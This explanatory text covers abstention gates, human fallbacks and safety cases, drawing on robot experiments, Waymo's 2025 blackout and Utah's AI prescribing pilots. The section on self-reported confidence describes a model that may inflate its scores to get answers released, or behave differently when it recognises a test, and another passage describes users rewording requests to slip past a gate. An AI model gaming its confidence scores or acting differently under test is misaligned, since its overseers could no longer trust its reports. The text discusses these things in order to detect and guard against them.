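Experiments with robots show how much help a working system may need. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model proposes four next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Conformal prediction, described earlier, then keeps the options that are probable enough. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

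Any model, however capable, would need to ask some of these questions. When someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the instruction doesn't specify which one. If one is metal, a wrong guess may start a fire.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each calibration example by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. The resulting guarantee covers the whole task without multiplying error rates or assuming that steps are independent.

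A robot arm then had to sort toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so a person had to be available in nearly every trial.

The guarantee covers the choice of step, not the robot's ability to carry it out. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

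When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias toward certain answer letters, the plans still met the 85% target, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%. If a helper is always available and always right, a worse model takes up more of people's time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

A model that is only reasoning can stop at any point without leaving an action half finished, so it is a good case for testing when to stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's comparison at every token, the short chunk of text that a model produces at each step. A small network uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops when this chance falls below the value of the fallback.

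With a perfect estimate, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed point before deciding, because some lines of reasoning look hopeless and then recover. If lines that look hopeless never recover, stopping at once is at least as good as waiting.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the gate set to abstain on 90% of them.

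| Model | Accuracy with no gate | Accuracy of released answers | Best other method | Right answers as a share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% | 9.1% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the gate discards more than half of Phi-3's right answers and nearly four-fifths of Qwen's. Stopping early also saves computation. At this abstention rate, the method saved 92% to 95% as much as a gate that decides from the question alone.

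The method gives the fallback the same value whenever the model stops. That suits mathematics, where a human expert can start over from the question. But if an agent has already changed the world, the fallback's value should depend on where the agent stops. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success if it continues a task. A person would succeed 80% of the time if given the task at the start, but only 50% of the time if given it half done. The agent should hand the task over at the start, but continue if it is already halfway through.

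### What a safe stop leaves out

Engineers of automated vehicles have long had to plan for trips that stop partway. The industry standard SAE J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue the trip. Some risk can remain in this state. For example, a car that stops in a junction instead of at the kerb may be stable, but it can block an ambulance.

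Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. At Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, Remote Assistance agents respond to these requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents answer specific requests but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

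On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

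Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo notes that this count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a city hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled,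 apparently confusing stops with cars.

Stopped cars can harm other people, which a count of stops doesn't measure. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one emergency crew spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was the fallback for a stalled car, and the same event had overloaded it too.

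### A fallback sized for an average day

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Each car's decision to ask an agent for help was reasonable if the agent would reply within seconds, but not once hundreds of cars had made the same decision.

If cars needed help independently of one another, a small staff would be enough. Among 1,000 cars that each need help 1% of the time, more than 20 would need it at once less than 0.2% of the time. But in a power cut, every car in the area meets dark traffic signals at the same time, so their needs for help are no longer independent.

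An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can form. Ten agents look after 800 cars, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day each car asks once every two hours, or about 7 requests a minute in total, and the agents can answer 10. During a blackout each moving car asks every ten minutes, or 80 requests a minute in total at first. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 100 cars are still moving. The other 700 have stopped, and each waits about 70 minutes for a reply. More than 650 of them stop within the first half hour. Doubling the staff would still leave 600 cars stopped, and keeping nearly all of them moving would take more than 70 agents.

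A company that measures the fallback's failure rate, f, on a quiet day gets a low value. In this example, f rises to nearly 100% during the blackout because the agents reply too late, even though they answer every request correctly and the cars are as accurate as before.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so somebody may have to free them in a particular order. That may be difficult for an assistance service that treats each car as a separate case.

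The event that causes robotaxis to request help can also cut their connection to the agents who answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A car that can't reach an agent needs a second fallback on board, such as pulling over by itself after a minute without a reply.

Outsiders can't yet calculate how much spare capacity remote-assistance services for autonomous vehicles have. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often the staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, one agent for every 43 cars could be more than enough or far too few.

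### Better systems and better surroundings

Some remedies make the system more capable, so it needs to stop less often. Others change its surroundings, so a stop or an error does less damage.

| Remedy | What it improves | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing hazards more reliably | Accuracy and coverage | Capability |
| Gathering more information before deciding | Accuracy and coverage | Capability of the whole system |
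| Backups, trial runs and holding folders | Cost of an error, cost of a stop | Surroundings |
| Reserve staff, early alerts, fewer cars on the road | Fallback's failure rate under load | Surroundings |
| A place to pull over | Cost of a stop | Surroundings |

After the blackout, Waymo added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals spike, so that staff can act sooner. It also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. In the queue example, cutting requests from one every ten minutes to one every 100 minutes would let ten agents handle them again.

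The second measure needs more scrutiny than the first. Knowing about a blackout is evidence that a signal is dark because the power is off, not because a camera missed the light, but it doesn't show whether crossing traffic will stop. If the cars also request help less often where crossing traffic is the main danger, the company has in effect made it easier for them to proceed without help, and their error rate when they do so may rise. Waymo would need to compare errors at dark signals before and after the change to find out.

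Waymo tracked the storm of November 18, 2026, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area robotaxi service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Operational measures such as reducing the fleet lower the number of cars that get stuck, but the cars still on the road need either better perception or a map of the flooding to avoid flooded streets.

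Waiting also uses up resources. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. An electric car uses charge to run its computers while it waits for advice, and it needs enough left to move when the advice comes.

A system that would otherwise stop can sometimes answer after gathering more information. The robots that Lewis and colleagues tested in simulated houses choose their next viewpoint by how much it should reduce the expected penalty for the final decision. With eight moves allowed, they answered 58% of questions, compared with 38% for the main rival method, and the average penalty per question fell slightly, from 0.396 to 0.384. *MASH* similarly trains a language model to answer questions with a search tool but penalizes each search, so that the model searches mainly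 when its own knowledge is insufficient. On questions that require several facts, accuracy was 7.6% higher than with earlier methods of limiting searches. Both approaches take time, which an urgent decision may not allow.

An agent's environment also affects whether it recovers from a mistake the gate missed. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents rarely noticed their own errors but often recovered, because the environment gave them rich feedback. Agents that operated a computer noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback. A team can therefore improve recovery without changing the model, for instance by adding automatic checks after each change.

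Some capability gains are available only where failed attempts can be discarded. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge agents' steps, then had it pick the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. Each attempt has to run in a separate copy of the environment. The method can't choose among several attempts at a payment, because each attempt moves real money.

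## Building and judging a safety case that relies on abstention

Someone has to decide whether a low error bound, a tested gate and a staffed fallback together justify putting a system into use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power make such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument splits one main claim into smaller ones and connects each of these to test results, records or proofs.

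In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed using the method for advanced AI and distinguished four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Goemans and colleagues (2024), several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a template for the argument from inability. It starts with the claim that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks and breaks that claim down into tasks on which the model should be tested. A case that relies on abstention is mostly an argument from control, because the predictor can make harmful errors and the gate has to stop them. If the predictor supplies its own confidence score, the case also depends on the predictor being trustworthy.

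The traditional method of building a safety case assumes that engineers first specify a system and then show that it meets the specification, and that the case stays valid until the next design change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method fails for AI. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Testers often have no agreed right answers and can only compare the system with whatever people used before. A company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes, or even know that it has. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep updating safety cases with results from tests and monitoring.

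### Six claims and what would defeat them

Every claim in a safety case has possible defeaters, which are findings that would make the claim unsafe to rely on. A case built on abstention needs at least six claims.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to the right failure rate | A list of possible harms, each traced to a rate and a denominator | A harm that the chosen rate doesn't count, such as a missed warning |
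| Withholding an output is safe | Trials that stop the system at every stage of its task | A case in which stopping hurt someone or left work half finished |
| The gate meets the limit | An upper bound from a fresh, marked sample, with the threshold fixed beforehand | A bound above the limit, overall or in a group that the limit should protect |
| The test resembles real use | The same model version, instructions and tools; regular checks of live outputs | A new kind of request, users who hunt for errors, or an unannounced update |
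| The fallback copes | Its error rate and delay on withheld cases at peak load | One event that causes many abstentions at once |
| Coverage is high enough that people leave the threshold alone | A forecast of the withheld share, set against what users and staff will accept; a log of changes | A looser setting that nobody retested, or users who get round the gate |

The limit itself is often unsettled. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows. No percentage can settle the question until "accuracy" is defined. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a program that never raises the alarm is 98% accurate and misses every case. For this use, the limit should apply to the share of sepsis cases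 that get no timely warning.

All six claims also have to hold at the same threshold. Suppose the service with 1,000 requests must keep its accepted error rate at 2%, and its reviewers can handle 200 withheld cases. By the earlier arithmetic, the best gate has to withhold 325 requests to meet the error limit, and withholding only 200 gives a rate of 3.25%. A safety case that took the error rate from one threshold and the reviewers' performance from another would look complete, but no threshold satisfies both requirements. The team needs more reviewers, a better score or a better model.

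Doubts about separate claims add up. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of the six claims can be only 53% sure of all of them if the doubts are independent, and only 40% sure if no two claims can be false together. To be at least 95% sure of the whole case however the doubts overlap, the reviewer needs them to total no more than 5 percentage points. A single 95% error bound could account for all 5.

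### The Utah acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face, and the system picks a treatment. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from pre-approved treatment pathways, offers only topical drugs, and doesn't cover severe acne. It must also hand a case to a doctor if it can't "confidently select a treatment", according to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a news summary reposted by Responsibility2nd (2026). That handover is the gate, and the fallback is Nolla's clinicians, whom patients can reach by telehealth around the clock, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe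 acne treatments*.

The legal basis is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract between two state offices and Nolla. It relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and expressly does not endorse the technology, so it isn't a safety case, but it includes some controls that a safety case would need. Nolla must follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal (Schedule B of the agreement) and may not use the permission for any other service. Changes to the proposal need written approval signed by all parties. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

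Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it ends near the 600th.

| Stage | Patients | Physician's review | 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| 2 | Next 500 or so | Checks prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | 0.6% |
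| 3 | Everyone after that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The bounds follow from the sample-size arithmetic given earlier, with one prescription per patient. Pooling two clean stages would give 0.5%.

A run without errors is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla states that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is less than 2%. At that rate, physicians would disagree on average 4 times in 100 cases and 20 times in 500, which gives upper bounds on the error rate of about 9% and 5.8%. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, since two doctors can choose different creams for the same patient and both be right. The safety case therefore needs a separate count of harmful prescriptions, using a definition written before the first patient enrolls.

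Counting patients can also overstate the evidence. If the system hands 20 of the first 100 patients to a clinician, the physicians review only 80 of its prescriptions, and if they find no errors, the bound is 3.7%. The reviewers' mistakes matter more. If they spot only half of the wrong prescriptions, the bounds double, to 6% after the first stage and 1.2% after the second. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the system can't catch an error that comes from something the patient left out, such as a pregnancy. Nolla could plant wrong recommendations in the first stage, when nothing reaches a patient without approval, to measure how many of the errors visible in the photographs and answers its physicians catch.

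A physician who reviews a recommendation has already seen the system's choice, which may influence their judgment, and fear of lawsuits could add to this influence. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient who sued. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did. Overruling an AI that turns out to be right is therefore legally risky, so doctors have a reason to agree with it. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% against one who had also read it beforehand. If Nolla's physicians chose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, their agreement would be better evidence, and they might be safer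 in court.

Fadul also told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If experts had graded 10,000 of them and found no harmful prescriptions, the upper bound would be 0.03%, far lower than any bound the first 600 patients could establish. The live stages are more useful for showing whether the test resembled real use. Blurred photographs, forgotten allergies and rashes that aren't acne may be more common among paying customers than in a test set.

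ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL describe the stages by the number of patients, but a safety case should also tie each stage to a result. The Utah Department of Commerce did this for a pilot of prescription renewals. It required more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. A system that barely passed would have 4 disagreements in 250 and 9 in 1,000, which give upper bounds on the disagreement rate of 3.6% and 1.6%.

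Another renewal pilot shows how a safety case can fail by bounding the wrong error rate. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and a physician has to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the physician finds no errors, the review bounds the error rate for that class at 1.2%. Because each class has its own review, easy renewals in one can't hide errors in another. Yet 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Tanner reports that the board recommended suspending the pilot and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Anderson gives the example of a patient whose latest blood results call for a different dose. A system that doesn't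 receive those results can't identify the patients who need a new dose, even with a stricter threshold for abstaining. Physicians who check renewals against the same incomplete record will miss the same patients. In early November, a practitioner was still authorizing every Doctronic request.

Once the acne pilot reaches its third stage, errors can go on for weeks before a sample reveals them. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, physicians check 50 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 2%. One week's sample has a 64% chance of including an error. Over three weeks the chance rises to 95%, but by then about 60 patients have received a wrong prescription. That many errors may be tolerable when the drug is a cream that irritates the skin, but not when it can kill.

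The best argument for the acne pilot is therefore probably its short list of treatments, which limits the harm from each wrong choice. The list can't prevent every harm, because if the system mistakes skin cancer for acne, the patient's cancer treatment is delayed. Weekly check-ins reduce this risk if patients who don't improve go to a clinician, as Fadul says they do.

Under a draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on November 24, 2026, a "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does checking afterwards or reviewing more outputs than one clinician can judge properly. Only the first of the acne pilot's three stages would qualify. The distinction between review before and after release applies to any gate. In a safety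 case, approval before release is part of the gate and lowers the wrong-output rate. A later check can't change what the patient has already received, but it may allow somebody to correct the treatment, and it provides evidence on whether the service should continue.

The state also receives monthly reports. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told KSL that these include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. To judge the gate, the state would also need the share of patients the system handed over, how long they waited, and how many of the reviewed prescriptions were wrong.

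### When the model reports its own confidence

The simplest gate has the model rate its confidence in each answer and withholds the answer if the rating is too low. The statistical bounds described earlier hold even if the rating is meaningless, as long as real use resembles the test. But a model that can recognize a test may rate its answers differently during one. The claim that the test resembles real use then needs separate evidence that the model reports its confidence honestly in both.

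*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a score as honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that it depends only on the data, the model class and the starting assumptions, and not on the consequences of the model giving it. An honest score can still be wrong, for example if the model overstates its confidence because it has seen too few examples. The score is dishonest if the model overstates its confidence to get its answer released.

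The proposed Scientist AI has a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Two features of its training should keep it honest. First, the training data separates facts from claims, so a web page's claim that a drug is safe enters the data as "this author claimed that the drug is safe". Second, training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. The effects of its released predictions never feed back into training, which rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for later states of the world.

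The same predictor serves as the gate, or guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm if the system goes ahead and if it abstains. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and makes the system abstain if going ahead raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, which means roughly doubling the odds. If the probability of harm is 1% after release and 0.1% after abstention, the log-odds differ by 2.3, so the system abstains. If the probabilities are 11% and 10%, the log-odds differ by only 0.1, so the system goes ahead. Comparing the two outcomes allows for situations in which stopping is itself dangerous.

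The guardrail fails when the predictor underestimates the harm, which is a false negative. Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they consider can't happen by chance and would take many false negatives that fit together. As an illustration separate from their theorem, if 20 steps of a harmful plan each had an independent 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, the chance of all 20 getting past would be about 1 in 10²⁶. A predictor that reliably let such a plan through would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. From these premises they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose use behind the guardrail carries more than a chosen level of harm.

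The argument doesn't cover harm that a single false negative can cause. In the illustration, a single step has a 5% chance of being missed. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes that arise because the predictor has too little data or computing power. A wrong drug dose is usually a mistake of this kind, so their theorem can't replace a marked sample in a medical safety case.

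The theorem also holds only if nobody selected the data to mislead the predictor, dangerous predictors are as rare as the argument supposes, and the process that separates facts from claims works. The paper gives requirements for that process but no finished algorithm. Even if these assumptions hold, safety is relative to what can be inferred from the data, so an honest predictor will miss a hazard that nothing in the data points to. People can also still misuse an honest predictor.

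Ordinary chatbots fall outside the argument because their developers train them partly on human ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the person rating it. A team that uses a chatbot's own confidence score therefore needs other evidence that the score is honest. The team can test this directly by asking the model the same questions twice, once without mentioning the gate and once with a warning that the system will withhold low-scoring answers. If the warning raises the scores without improving the answers, the scores depend on their consequences and aren't honest. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned about the gate in some other way. The team can also take the score from a separate model or an outside checker, which has to pass the same statistical test but has less opportunity to adjust its scores to get answers released.

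### Pressure to loosen the threshold

Users notice every abstention but miss most wrong answers. In the 1,000-request example, the gate that releases only the high group withholds 400 answers and lets through 6 errors. Suppose users complain about every withheld answer and one in five wrong answers. The company then receives about 401 complaints. If it also releases the medium group, complaints fall to about 107, but wrong answers rise from 6 to 36. A manager who judges the service by complaints will loosen the gate and believe the service has improved.

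A safety case should therefore state the lowest coverage that users and staff will accept, and explain how the company determined it. If the threshold that meets the error limit gives less coverage than this, the case fails before launch, even if the company promises not to change the threshold. For systems that pass, the threshold should be part of the approved design. The Utah agreement requires all parties to sign changes to the proposal, which would have this effect if the proposal specifies the threshold.

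Users can also get past a gate by rewording a request until the system answers. If each wording of a low-group request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts will, and 60% of the answers that get through will be wrong. A test that sends each request once would miss this. The system can keep abstaining when a user rewords the same question, or testers can measure the effect by letting people retry as they would in real use.

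### Whether people check less

If a system sometimes abstains, users may also reasonably trust its other answers more and check them less. The safety case then needs to bound the number of wrong answers that get past both the gate and the user.

Suppose the example system has no gate and users catch 80% of its 96 wrong answers, so about 19 get past them. A gate that withholds the low group leaves 36 wrong answers. If users still catch 80%, about 7 get past them. If they relax and catch only 40%, about 22 do, slightly more than with no gate. Users must catch more than about 47% of the remaining wrong answers for the gate to reduce the number that get past them. The gate helps most when users were hardly checking answers before it was added.

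The trial of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues can't show whether abstention affects how many errors users catch, because its gate let no wrong predictions through. A better experiment would give two groups the same wrong answers mixed in with right ones, with one group using a system that sometimes abstains and the other a system that always answers, and compare how many wrong answers each group caught. It should run for weeks, because trust builds up with use. A team that relies on users to catch errors needs such a result for its own users.

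### When a better model voids the certificate

A more capable model can exceed an error limit that the old model met, even if the threshold stays the same. This could happen if a new model raised the example system's full accuracy from 90.4% to 95% but gave higher confidence scores.

| At the old threshold | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Released outputs | 900 | 980 |
| Wrong outputs released | 36 | 45 |
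| Accepted error rate | 4% | 4.6% |
| Non-delivery rate | 13.6% | 6.5% |

The new model makes fewer mistakes and delivers many more correct answers. But it no longer meets a 4% limit on the accepted error rate, because the gate withholds only 5 of its 50 wrong outputs. A stricter threshold may bring the rate below 4% and keep coverage above 90%, but only a new test can show whether it does.

Other claims in the safety case can also stop being true. People may bring harder questions to a better model, which changes the mix of requests. The requests it still abstains on may be harder than before, which raises the fallback's error rate. If reviewers receive only 20 requests in 1,000 instead of 100, they get less practice. If the new model's mistakes look more plausible, fewer users will catch them.

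When retesting a new model, experts can reuse their old marks wherever it gives the same output as the old model to the same request. If the two models agree on 90% of 3,000 marked outputs, experts have to mark only the other 300, plus any outputs that the new gate releases and the old one withheld. This works well for a system that chooses from a short list of treatments, but poorly for one that writes long answers, which rarely match word for word. The old sample is no longer a fair test if the developer used it to train the new model or choose the new threshold, and it doesn't cover new kinds of request.

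A company that rents its model also needs to know when the model changes. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to keep a written record of which version of each AI tool they run, according to Nonalgorithmic. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the company can keep the tested one until it has tested the next. Otherwise, it can send the same few hundred requests every day and compare the scores and coverage with those from the original test. If either shifts suddenly, a person should go back to approving every output until a new sample meets the limit.

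### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a safety case that relies on abstention can work through these questions. An unanswered question is a reason to withhold approval.

1. What harm does the limit prevent, and does the chosen rate count every instance of it, including harm that follows an abstention?
2. What would a system that always abstained score under this limit? If it would pass, where does the case set a minimum for coverage?
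3. What full accuracy does the target require, and does the model have it in every group that the limit protects?
4. Did the team fix the threshold, the definition of an error and the size of the sample before it saw the results?
5. Who marked the outputs, what information did they have that the system lacked, and how many planted errors did they catch?
6. Where does the confidence score come from, and could the model gain anything by inflating it?
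7. How often does the fallback fail on the cases it actually receives, and what happens if a hundred times as many arrive in an hour?
8. Do the error rate, the coverage and the fallback's workload all come from the same threshold?
9. Who can change the threshold or the model, who has to agree, and how would an outsider find out?
10. Which results would take the system out of use, and who has the authority to do it the same day?
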